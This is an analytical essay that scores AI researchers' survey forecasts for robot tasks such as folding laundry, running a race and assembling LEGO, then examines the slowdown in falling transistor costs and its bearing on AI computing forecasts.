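*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates from the first three surveys, and its journal version (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) gives the number of responses in 2022. AI Impacts published the fourth survey only in September 2026, and its figures here come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Human-level machines must do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so they can't arrive before machines that can fold laundry or wire a house.

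The method has changed little. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the main differences between the surveys as a few new questions and, from 2023, a larger set of venues. According to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts compared paid with unpaid invitations in a pilot, then offered everyone $50. The response rate still fell, from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In the fourth survey, AI Impacts also removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

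Low response rates matter most if the people who reply hold unusual views. In 2023, researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this strongly affected the results. Portfolio reports that the fourth survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

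For physical tasks, the choice of venues may be a bigger weakness. All six cover machine learning or AI in general, and none is a robotics conference. The surveys also assigned tasks at random, so many of the people who gave a date for folding laundry had probably never worked with a robot. They may have known much more about how fast learning algorithms were improving than about robot grippers.

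### What the questions asked

The 2016 survey had 32 tasks, three of which require a robot to move or handle things in the real world. The 2023 survey kept all 32 and added seven, including one for electricians. A separate set of questions asked about whole occupations, including truck driving. The physical items are:

- **Laundry:** "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee."
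- **Race:** "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets," with a two-legged robot body.
- **LEGO:** "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions," with robot hardware that nobody has specialised for the purpose.
- **Wiring:** "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home," after a one-sentence description of the task and the information a human electrician would get, with no further help.
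- **Truck driving:** machines can carry out the occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers."

Each item sets a different standard. The laundry robot only has to match an ordinary shop worker, while the racing robot has to beat the best runners in the world. The LEGO robot has to build any set, including those with thousands of pieces, but it doesn't have to be fast. The state of the art was modest when the survey began. As context for the LEGO question, respondents read that a robot had recently learned to join single large pieces.

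### How the dates moved

| Item | 2016 survey: years with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 2016 survey: 50% date, both question wordings combined | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2018, late 2021, mid-2026 | Early 2022 | 50% by 2033; answers 0.7 years lower than in 2022 |
| Race | 2021, 2026, 2036 | Early 2028 | 50% by 2033; answers 3.5 years lower |
| LEGO | 2021, 2026, 2031 | Late 2024 | 50% by 2033; answers 0.4 years higher |
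| Wiring | Not asked | Not asked | 50% in 2040 |
| Truck driving | | 2027 | Answers 0.1 years higher than in 2022 |

The median answers for the three dates were 2, 5.5 and 10 years for laundry; 5, 10 and 20 for the race; and 5, 10 and 15 for LEGO. The survey closed at the end of June 2016, so the ten-year dates fell in mid-2026. By December 2026, only laundry's 90% date had passed.

The 2033 dates for laundry, the race and LEGO are upper limits, because these tasks are not among those that respondents expected to take more than ten years from 2023. Grace and colleagues count only four such tasks in one passage but name six in another. The longer tasks include wiring, at 17 years.

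Only the race forecast clearly moved between 2022 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval for its change runs from 0.3 to 6.8 years lower, while the intervals for laundry, LEGO and truck driving all include no change. Seven of the 32 tasks moved clearly earlier in that year, and the race was the only one of them that needed a robot. With 32 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so the race result alone is weak evidence. Most of the other six tasks concerned language, sound or images, and that pattern is more convincing.

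Respondents counted years from the time of the survey, so someone who answered "five years" in both 2022 and 2023 had moved the forecast date back by a year. The forecast for laundry seems to have drifted in this way. In 2016, the typical respondent expected an even chance that AI could do laundry by late 2021, but in 2023 researchers still placed this in the future.

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a separate survey from late 2019, in which forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier. But the researchers who had also taken part in 2016 moved their forecast for human-level machines back, from 2062 to 2076. That group was small, so the change may be due to chance.

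For the fourth survey, Portfolio gives dates only for human-level machines and for the automation of all occupations. The date for human-level machines moved five years earlier, to 2042. The dates for laundry and LEGO may not have moved by the same amount, since in the previous survey they hardly moved while the date for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

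The question wording that doubled the predicted wait for human-level machines in 2023 also affects forecasts of single tasks. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2016, respondents asked for a number of years gave a 50% chance of an AI-written top-40 song within 10 years, while those asked for the chance within 10 years put it at 27.5%.

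Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives better forecasts, so they give both equal weight. They combine the answers as follows:

1. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.
2. For each respondent, they find the curve that comes closest to the three pairs. They use the gamma distribution, which starts at zero and can have a long tail of late dates.
3. They average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent i gives to the task being feasible within t years, the combined forecast is F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t).
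4. The combined 50% date is the time at which F(t) reaches 0.5.

Adamczewski points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. The way they are combined affects the laundry verdict. Suppose three researchers give 90% dates of 8, 10 and 40 years, and put the chance of success within 10 years at 95%, 90% and 20%. Their median 90% date is 10 years, but their average probability for that date is only 68%. A single cautious respondent can therefore push the combined 90% date far beyond the median one. Laundry has passed its respondents' median 90% date but may not have passed the 90% date of their combined curve.

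The samples in 2016 were also small. Across both wordings, 30 researchers answered the laundry question, 28 the race question and 35 the LEGO question. The "10 years" for laundry is therefore the median of only about 15 answers. With so few answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median of all researchers runs roughly from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest, which could span several years. The 2023 samples were much larger, with about 250 estimates for each task.

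The question's wording does not shift the forecasts for the three robot tasks in a consistent direction. Adding the second wording barely changed the median for laundry, from 5.5 years to 5.6, but raised it from 10 years to 11.8 for the race and lowered it from 10 years to 8.4 for LEGO. Part of this difference comes from averaging curves instead of taking the middle answer. The LEGO task was late by the end of 2024 under the 8.4-year median, but only in mid-2026 under the 10-year median.

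### "Feasible" and "done"

The survey counts a task as feasible if a laboratory with the best resources could get a machine to do it after less than a year of trying. Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would want to try. The forecasts are therefore about capability rather than business decisions, but this makes them much harder to score.

If a robot publicly performs a task, the task was feasible, and probably had been for up to a year, because the definition of feasibility allows a laboratory almost a year of work. The lack of a public success is much weaker evidence that a task was infeasible, since a laboratory may have had the ability but spent its money on something else, or may have succeeded without telling anyone.

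To show that the laundry forecast was too fast, a critic has to establish that in mid-2026 no leading laboratory could have built a good enough robot by mid-2027. Nobody can observe this directly, so the best available evidence is failure by well-funded organisations with a strong reason to succeed. Such evidence exists for laundry because several companies want to sell household robots, but it is scarce for LEGO because a robot that builds toy sets would earn very little.

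The standard also gets easier to meet as budgets grow, and the best-resourced AI laboratories of 2026 can spend far more than any could in 2016. A task that would need a thousand engineers for a year might count as feasible now, even if the underlying science had barely advanced. It's unclear whether respondents allowed for this.

A defender of the forecasts can almost always say that a laboratory could have done the task. Taken to the extreme, this defense would make the forecasts impossible to refute. A reasonable compromise is to call a forecast too fast only if a full year has passed since its 90% date and well-funded groups have publicly tried the task and failed to do it as worded. The laundry forecast can't meet the first condition before mid-2027.

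| Item | Status in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Feasible by April 2026, and probably a year before that | Met, slightly ahead of the 50% date |
| Laundry | Probably not feasible at a shop worker's speed | Probable slow miss, too early to confirm |
| LEGO | Probably not feasible | Open, late against the median |
| Wiring | Almost certainly not feasible | Open |
| Truck driving | Driverless on some routes | Open |

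### The robot races in Beijing

The race looked like one of the hardest tasks, but robots achieved it before any of the others. On 19 April 2025, Beijing's Yizhuang district held a half-marathon (21.1 kilometres) for people and humanoid robots, with the robots in a separate lane on the same route. Twenty-one robots started and six finished. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, with one fall and three battery changes. It navigated by following a human runner who carried a signal transmitter, and people steered many of the other robots by remote control.

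A year later, on 19 April 2026, an autonomous robot from the phone maker Honor won the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to press reports. A second Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person was steering it, and the rules multiplied the times of steered robots by 1.2.

| Runner | Distance and time | Average speed | Time for 5 km at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
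| Tiangong Ultra, 2025 | Half-marathon in 2:40:42 | 7.9 km/h | 38:05 |
| Honor robot, self-navigating, 2026 | Half-marathon in 50:26 | 25.1 km/h | 11:57 |
| Honor robot, remotely steered, 2026 | Half-marathon in 48:19 | 26.2 km/h | 11:27 |
| Berihu Aregawi, 2021 men's road record | 5 km in 12:49 | 23.4 km/h | 12:49 |

The self-navigating robot ran the half-marathon much faster than any human has. Its pace over the 21 kilometres would beat Aregawi's 5-kilometre record by 52 seconds.

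The survey asked whether a well-resourced laboratory could, within a year, arrange a 5-kilometre race between a robot and the fastest people in the world. A company whose robot is already faster than they are over four times the distance plainly could. The robot did not run a 5-kilometre race or compete against the world's fastest people, and its separate lane meant that it did not have to overtake anyone. These points would matter if the survey had asked whether the race had happened.

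Remote control is a more serious objection, because the survey introduced its items as tasks for AI. When a person steers a robot, its run demonstrates its motors and balance but not its ability to navigate. Tiangong Ultra's run would therefore have been a doubtful case even at a higher speed. The objection does not apply to Honor's winner, which was not steered remotely.

Battery life matters little over 5 kilometres. Even the 2025 winner, Tiangong Ultra, could probably have run that far without a battery change, since it used four batteries over the full distance, an average of one for every 5.3 kilometres.

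The result came 9.8 years after the survey closed. Among respondents who were asked for a year, the median forecast was an even chance within 10 years, and the combined forecast was 11.8 years. The definition allows the task to have become feasible up to a year before the race, which would put the date as early as about April 2025. At that time the fastest robot at the event ran at a pace of 38 minutes for 5 kilometres, three times the human record. Almost anyone who scored the item that week would have judged it unmet and far off. Verdicts on robot tasks can go out of date within a year, so those from 2023 should carry little weight now.

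In 2023, researchers had also moved their forecast for running robots in the right direction while leaving those for laundry and LEGO roughly unchanged, which fits what happened later. A running robot needs strong motors, cooling and balance, but it touches only the ground, so it doesn't need the dexterous hands that have held back household robots.

### Folding laundry

The laundry item requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as someone who does it for a living. Robots have made more progress on quality than on speed. Robots in several laboratories can now pick up a crumpled garment and fold it, but a robot that folds more slowly than the worker does not meet the standard.

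Recent experiments set generous time limits. *Value as Memory* (2026) describes a test in which a robot has 240 seconds to pull a crumpled garment from the corner of a table into its workspace, turn it if necessary, fold it and push it aside without letting it come undone. At that limit, the robot would fold 15 garments an hour and need more than three hours for 50 shirts. If a shop worker needs 30 seconds per shirt, the robot would have to be eight times as fast to match that pace.

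The four-minute limit in October 2026 suggests that robots were still far from the speed of shop staff, because people who design a test usually set the limit where the robot has a fair chance of success. The limit is a maximum, though, so the robot may often finish sooner, and the researchers were studying a training method and had little reason to aim for speed. In its early press test, 1X's NEO took two minutes on one piece of clothing, even with a person controlling it.

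The standards for quality are similarly modest. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a set of robot tests in real homes, includes a towel-folding task with a five-step scale for partial progress. The steps are walking forward, picking up the towel on one side, folding it in half, picking up the other side and folding it in half again. Another task gives the robot 150 seconds to put one T-shirt and one pair of pants into a washing machine whose lid is already open. Neither task measures whether a robot can fold shirts with straight edges and equal widths, which a clothing shop needs so that they stack.

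A fair reading of the laundry item requires a robot to turn a mixed heap of clothes into neat piles without human help. Industrial laundries already use machines that fold garments in seconds, but a person normally has to spread out each garment and place it in the machine, which is the part that is hard for robots. The laundry item, unlike the LEGO item, does not rule out specialised hardware, so a rich laboratory might have been able to do the task long ago by combining such a machine with a robot arm that feeds it. But a laboratory that could do this quickly would have a valuable product, which makes it less likely that one has had the ability and not used it.

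Laundry is therefore probably a slow miss, at least against the median answers. If someone demonstrates a robot doing the task at shop speed in spring 2027, that will mean the task was feasible in mid-2026, and the forecast will count as late against the median but not as a slow miss.

One probable miss is only weak evidence of poor calibration, since even a well-calibrated group misses some of its 90% dates. Laundry is the only one of the three tasks from 2016 whose 90% date has passed, so it is the only one that could have failed this test so far. The error against the median is more informative. Respondents gave laundry a 50% chance within 5.5 years, and it has now taken at least 10.5 years, nearly twice as long.

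### LEGO sets, wiring and trucks

Assembling LEGO is hard for a robot because it must succeed with any set. In 2026, the best household robots in simulation had an implied reliability of about 98.4% per step, assuming 50 steps per chore. At that rate, a robot would finish a 500-piece set about three times in 10,000 attempts. Finishing nine sets in ten would require 99.98% reliability per piece. Retries would improve these odds, but a robot may not detect that it has pressed a small brick onto the wrong stud until a later piece doesn't fit.

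The ban on specialised hardware rules out a gripper shaped to hold studs, which would remove much of the difficulty, but probably allows an ordinary two-armed robot with standard hands. A special-purpose machine would therefore fail the item even if it assembled many sets.

The median date for the LEGO task passed in mid-2026, and the 90% date is mid-2031. Until then, the forecast can't be counted as too fast. The lack of a reported success is also less informative for this task than for any other on the list, because no company has a strong commercial reason to try it. A laboratory that wanted to demonstrate dexterity might surprise people, as Honor did with running.

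Researchers were much more cautious about wiring, giving robots an even chance of doing it only by 2040. An electrician has to drill through studs, pull cable, fix boxes to walls and connect wires safely, in a building that differs from the last one. A robot would also have to plan this work from a one-sentence instruction. The caution looks sensible so far, but the forecast is only three years old, so it is too early to tell whether researchers have corrected their earlier optimism.

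The 2016 survey gave an even chance that AI could drive trucks by 2027, so the forecast hasn't yet missed even its median date. The 2027 date comes from the summary of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, because the row labels in the paper's table of answers by region are probably in the wrong order. The table gives truck drivers 31 to 46 years and surgeons only 10 to 20, while the summary puts surgeons at 2053. The row marked "retail salesperson", at 10 to 13 years, fits truck drivers much better.

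In the spring of 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks, although it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. But the survey question covered the whole occupation, including city streets, snow, loading yards and routes that no company has mapped, and it required machines to be cheaper than drivers. A service on selected Texas highways would fall well short of that forecast, though it would satisfy a forecast that driverless trucks will exist by 2027.

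## The slowdown in the falling cost of transistors

Some AI forecasts assume a rate at which computing gets cheaper. For decades, much of the drop in computing's cost came from cheaper transistors, the tiny switches on a computer chip. The cost of making a transistor fell by roughly 20–30% a year, but the decline slowed in the 2010s, and some in the industry think it stopped.

### What Moore predicted

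In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, the article behind "Moore's law". It was about the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Many people now take the law more broadly, to mean that chips get twice as powerful every two years or so.

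A chip's silicon and packaging cost about the same however many components it holds, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But each addition makes a fault more likely, and a fault can ruin the chip, so beyond some number the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He also forecast that a component would cost a tenth as much to make in 1970 as in 1965, a fall of 37% a year.

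According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. The forecast still held up well. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he reported that circuits had become about 65,000 times more complex, largely because engineers had packed components more tightly. He then slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

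### Density, cost and speed

People use "Moore's law" for three trends that used to move together:

- Transistor density is the number of transistors on each square millimetre of silicon.
- Cost per transistor is the manufacturing cost of a chip divided by the number of its transistors.
- Chip speed, or clock rate, is the number of basic steps a processor takes each second.

Speed stalled first, around 2004, when chips became too hot to run any faster without expensive cooling. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2021) examined the effect on Intel's desktop processors. He found that their scores on a standard test of whole-number calculations rose 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% a year from 2000 to 2004, and only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

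Density kept rising, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. When people disagree about whether Moore's law is dead, those who say it is may therefore be talking about cost and the others about density.

### How smaller transistors became cheaper

Chipmakers print many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. They name each generation of chip technology after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 28 or 14. These names once described real dimensions, but *The Node Is Nonsense* points out that most critical features of a "7-nanometre" transistor are considerably larger than 7 nanometres.

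Flamm expresses the cost of a transistor as a product of two things:

cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of working silicon) × area per transistor

The old rate of decline follows from this in four steps:

1. A new generation shrinks the smallest dimension by 30%, to 0.7 of its previous length.
2. The area of a transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was, or about half.
3. If a square millimetre of working silicon costs the same to process as before, the cost per transistor also halves.
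4. With a new generation every three years, the annual fall is 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or 21%. With one every two years, it is 1 − 0.5^(1/2), or 29%.

New generations of chip technology arrived roughly every three years until the mid-1990s, and then about every two years until 2014. This pace gives Flamm's range of 20–30% for the annual fall in transistor costs.

Each new generation of chips needed more elaborate processing, which raised the cost of a wafer. But from time to time the industry moved to larger wafers, which made each square millimetre much cheaper to process. The last such change, to wafers 300 millimetres across, came around 2002. In 2005 Intel expected 450-millimetre wafers to arrive with its 22-nanometre generation. That generation came in 2012 without them, and no chipmaker had introduced them by 2020.

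### How a more expensive wafer cancels the gain

The table applies Flamm's formula to an imaginary wafer that costs $5,000 and holds a trillion working transistors.

| New generation | Wafer cost | Transistors per wafer | Cost per billion transistors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old wafer) | $5,000 | 1 trillion | $5.00 | |
| Density doubles, wafer costs 15% more | $5,750 | 2 trillion | $2.88 | −42% |
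| Density doubles, wafer costs 50% more | $7,500 | 2 trillion | $3.75 | −25% |
| Density and wafer cost both rise 60% | $8,000 | 1.6 trillion | $5.00 | None |
| Density rises 15%, wafer costs 50% more | $7,500 | 1.15 trillion | $6.52 | +30% |

According to SemiWiki, the industry's old rule of thumb was that each generation doubled transistor density and raised wafer cost by 15%. The site puts the saving per transistor at about 35%, which is less than those figures imply. Transistors stop getting cheaper once wafer cost rises as fast as density.

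*The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, which describes an update to the chip industry's roadmap, found that transistor density had failed to double with each generation since 2008. Wafer costs also began to rise faster. On Intel's figures, the cost of processing a given area rose 9–18% with each generation from 2004 to 2012, and 29% with the 14-nanometre generation in 2014. One reason was double patterning, in which makers split a layer's pattern between two exposures because the machines that print circuits could no longer draw the finest lines in one pass.

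### The claim that costs stopped falling at 28 nanometres

In March 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, who ran the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, argued that the cost of transistors had already stopped falling. In *28 nm*, Or-Bach (2014) expected the 28-nanometre generation, which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had started mass-producing around 2012, to remain the cheapest per transistor "for many years". He expected later generations to fit more transistors into the same space without saving money, and in most cases to make the same product more expensive. He quoted Moore's original wording about minimum cost to argue that this meant the end of Moore's law, even if density kept rising.

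In a version of his argument for this published elsewhere, Or-Bach (2014) relied partly on the parts of a chip that shrink badly, such as on-chip memory and the circuits that handle outside signals. Or-Bach and Louie (2014) added that memory already filled more than half of an advanced chip, and that the area of memory no longer halved with each generation after 28 nanometres.

Suppose that half of a chip's area is logic, which shrinks by 50%, and half is memory, which shrinks by only 20%. The new chip takes up 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 of the old area. If the wafer costs 50% more, the chip costs 0.65 × 1.5 = 0.975 of what it did before, so the higher wafer cost cancels nearly all of the saving from the smaller area.

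Or-Bach had a commercial interest in this conclusion because his company offered 3D integration, another way to fit more onto a chip. That September, he narrowed the claim to "most designs" in the subtitle of *Paradigm Shift in Semiconductor Industry* (Or-Bach, 2014).

About a decade later, Milind Shah of Google reached a similar result. At IEDM, an industry conference, he presented a chart of the cost of 100 million gates, the small groups of transistors that carry out logical operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, the cost was flat or rising in every generation after 28 nanometres. The chart sets the 28-nanometre cost to one, so it shows relative costs, not dollar amounts.

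Chip companies also behaved as if the claim were true. Nvidia and AMD, which design graphics chips and pay other firms to make them, had good reason to want the densest chips available. Yet both skipped the 20-nanometre generation and didn't move on until five years after their first 28-nanometre products, according to Flamm. Both had complained publicly about costs, as had Qualcomm and Broadcom. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018), an earlier version of the same study, also quotes a marketing director at Samsung's chipmaking business, who said in 2015 that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would continue to rise. His admission is strong evidence because Samsung was trying to sell 14-nanometre chips.

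### Reasons to doubt a complete stop

Several of the charts that seem to confirm the stall may come from one source, and so may not be independent evidence. Sekar (2016), in *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, wrote on MonolithIC 3D's blog that a cost table from the consultancy IBS had confirmed Or-Bach's claim. The best-known chart of rising cost per gate, which Flamm reprints, appears to come from Handel Jones of IBS. Flamm advises caution with such charts because their assumptions about products, volumes and costs are rarely given. However, Or-Bach (2016), in *28nm Was Last Node of Moore's Law*, cited a slide from Samsung, and the decisions of Nvidia and AMD did not depend on any consultancy's chart.

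The main evidence against a stall came from Intel. In *Moore's Law*, Holt (2016), then the company's head of manufacturing, agreed that the cost of wafers was rising faster than before, but said that larger gains in density had made up for it. Flamm read the values in the next table off a slide that Holt showed investors in 2015.

| Intel generation | Year | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
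|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nanometres | 2002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45 nanometres | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 22 nanometres | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nanometres | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

On Intel's figures, transistors kept getting cheaper well after 2012, and their cost fell 22% a year between the last two generations. But the average fall over the 12 years was about 17% a year, so even these figures show a slower decline than the old 20–30%.

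Intel also revised its historical cost figures. A 2012 slide had shown costs falling by about 30% a year up to 2007 and by about 18% a year from then to 2012. The 2015 slide put the decline at 12–18% a year over the same period, followed by an acceleration. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition of density, apparently from a count of the transistors on real chips to a theoretical figure that ignores the extra space needed for wiring. If he is right, the 2015 slide is weak evidence that costs were falling as fast as before.

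How fast the cost per transistor falls each year depends on the time between generations as well as the saving from each one. On the same slide, the cost per transistor of Intel's next generation, at 10 nanometres, was 41% below that of 14 nanometres. Over the usual two years, the cost would have fallen by 23% a year. By the time of Flamm's 2021 version, the wait was approaching five years, which would make the fall 10% a year.

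Intel and its critics could also both have been right, because large producers spread their fixed costs over more chips. Printing a chip requires a set of masks, the plates that carry its pattern. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nanometres and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the newer masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to a wafer that costs roughly $6,000 to $10,000 to process. Over 100,000 wafers, they add only $100 to $180. Intel was selling hundreds of millions of processors a year, so masks added little to the cost of each one, while a small company's transistors could have become more expensive.

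Design costs increase the difference. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million a decade later. Strictly, manufacturing cost excludes design, but a company choosing between an old generation and a new one has to pay for design as well as manufacturing.

### What chip prices suggest

Manufacturing costs are mostly secret, so Flamm also looked at prices. If costs had continued to fall by 20–30% a year, competition should have pushed prices down at a similar rate.

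| Price index | Earlier change per year | Later change per year |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean exports of DRAM, a computer's main memory | −38% (2005–2011) | +2% (2011–2016) |
| South Korean exports of flash memory | −27% (2005–2011) | −13% (2011–2016) |
| Memory chips made in Japan | −29% (2005–2011) | −14% (2011–2016) |
| US microprocessors | −48% (1999–2005) | −3% (2011–2015) |

All four indexes slowed sharply at about the time of the supposed stall, but none of them measures cost. By 2011 three companies accounted for 80–90% of DRAM sales, so weaker competition could have kept prices up even while costs fell.

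The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel dispute the microprocessor figures. They argue that from about 2006 Intel left its list prices mostly unchanged and gave large customers private discounts on older chips. To avoid this problem, they compared only newly introduced models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year both before and after 2008. Flamm replies that nobody outside Intel can check the discounts, and that an antitrust case revealed heavy discounts on new chips before 2006 as well. He also thinks they probably got their result because they left relevant chip features out of the analysis. Their objection concerns only Intel and doesn't explain why the fall in memory prices slowed at the same time.

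The evidence for a slowdown is strong because it comes from prices, customers, manufacturers and even Intel's average. The evidence that costs stopped falling altogether at 28 nanometres is weaker and depends on the kind of chip, the number produced and the costs included.

### Wafer prices at two nanometres

TSMC's 2-nanometre technology, N2, went into volume production at two sites in Taiwan, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*. N2 wafer prices are known only from press reports, which disagree. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper for the $30,000 figure, while PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* reports only $22,000 to $24,000. A wafer from the previous, 3-nanometre generation costs about $20,000, according to Design & Reuse. Ten years earlier, wafers cost less than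 $5,000, according to HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* notes that N2 fits about 15% more transistors in the same area than the 3-nanometre generation. If the same share of chips works in both generations, the reported prices imply the following.

| Price of an N2 wafer | Increase over a $20,000 wafer | Change in price per transistor |
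|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | 10% | −4% |
| $24,000 | 20% | +4% |
| $30,000 | 50% | +30% |

Even at the lowest N2 wafer price, transistors cost about as much as before. To match the old rule of thumb, N2 wafers would have to cost about $13,000, a third less than 3-nanometre wafers. These prices include TSMC's profit, so manufacturing costs may have risen less. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) tries to separate manufacturing cost from profit for TSMC's newest generations, but it has to rely on TechInsights' own cost model as well as TSMC's filings.

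A later generation may widen the gap. Reports mention wafers at up to $45,000, but TechNode links that price to 1.4-nanometre technology, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* links it to 1.6-nanometre technology.

One longer series contradicts the claim of a complete stall. The website Live in the Future combined estimated TSMC wafer prices with published transistor densities. It puts the price of a billion transistors at $2.77 for the 28-nanometre generation in 2011, $0.97 for 3 nanometres in 2022 and $1.18 for 2 nanometres in 2025. The price therefore fell by about 9% a year until 2022 and then rose. The data are rough, and the series probably makes the decline look too fast, because published densities tend to describe tightly packed logic, while real chips also contain memory and wiring. Even so, the 9% annual fall is half the 18% that the series gives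 for 2004 to 2011.

### Did the slowdown break a stated range?

The slowdown counts as a slow miss only if a forecaster gave a range and the outcome fell below it. The obvious place to look for such a forecast is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a joint plan by chip industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Its 2011 edition looked 15 years ahead, to 2026. ITRS (2011) describes it as a "basic premise" that smaller components would further reduce the cost per function, which it says had historically fallen by about 25–29% a year.

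That span describes the past. The roadmap's stated purpose was to identify what engineers would have to develop for the industry to stay on the trend, so its premise is closer to a target than a prediction. Intel's Paolo Gargini had given nearly the same numbers a decade earlier in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*, where 25–30% a year also described the past. Flamm's 20–30% applies only if new generations keep arriving every two or three years and wafer costs rise very slowly.

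Obeng, Knight and Martinez warned in *Strategies for Closing the ITRS Funding Gap* (2008) that Moore's law has no basis in physics and so is not guaranteed to continue. It holds for a new generation of chips only if manufacturers can cut costs despite the added complexity.

None of these statements gives a 10% or 90% value for the future rate, so the slowdown contradicted an assumed trend rather than a stated range. An analyst who assumed that costs would fall 20–30% a year after 2012 would have predicted too fast a decline, because even the favourable series from Live in the Future stays far below 20%. An analyst who used the price-performance of AI chips might not have made this error, since chips can also improve through better design.

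Intel's expectation of larger wafers at 22 nanometres is the closest thing to a missed date. Only this one expectation failed, and it failed gradually, but it mattered because the earlier rate of decline in transistor costs had depended on larger wafers to offset rising processing costs.

The industry had earlier been wrong in the opposite direction. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) records that the 1994 American roadmap assumed dimensions would shrink by 30% every three years, but they shrank that much every two. By Flamm's formula, costs fall 21% a year on a three-year cycle and 29% on a two-year cycle. People who extended the past rate were thus too cautious in 1994 and too optimistic in 2011, so extrapolation alone does not explain either error.

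Or-Bach's 2014 forecast of no further decline for "many years" is hard to score because it has no end date. Shah's chart supports it, but if the series from Live in the Future is right, the forecast was wrong within two years. Even if costs kept falling slowly, it was probably closer to the outcome than the roadmap's historical decline of 25–29% a year.

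## The price of computing as an input to AI forecasting models

The slower decline in transistor costs that Flamm documented affects AI forecasts mainly through price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Price-performance can keep rising after transistors stop getting cheaper, because designers can get more calculations out of each transistor and a chip's price includes much more than the cost of making it.

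### How chips improve without cheaper transistors

Training an AI system mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip with circuits built for that job does more of it per transistor than a general-purpose chip. Switching to specialised circuits brings a large gain, but the switch can be made only once.

Chips also gain from using shorter numbers. Early AI chips worked mainly with numbers 32 or 16 binary digits (bits) long, but 8 bits are enough for many AI calculations. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast is discussed below, expected a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double the calculations per dollar.

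A third gain comes from using more of each chip's theoretical speed. Cotra first assumed that AI developers would use a third of it, but by 2022 they were using about half, which gives 1.5 times as much useful work from the same hardware. She also estimated that moving data accounts for 70–80% of a chip's cost, and thought that keeping memory closer to the circuits could cut the total by a factor of about three. This looks optimistic, because if the cost of moving data fell to match the cost of the arithmetic, the total would fall by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.5.

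Transistor costs are a weak guide to price-performance because profit margins can move prices in either direction. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* notes that TSMC has raised its prices as its technology overtook Intel's. Sellers can also absorb a large rise in manufacturing cost by accepting a smaller margin. Intel's Core i9-14900K desktop chip has around 25 billion transistors and costs about $550, while a top Intel desktop chip of about a decade earlier had just over 2 billion and cost just under $600. If the older chip cost $30 to make, a chip with 12 times as many transistors at the same cost per transistor would cost $360 to make, still less than the i9-14900K's selling price.

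### What a dollar of AI chips bought

The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated the price-performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Performance here means calculations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones scores the same in both formats, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself count as an improvement.

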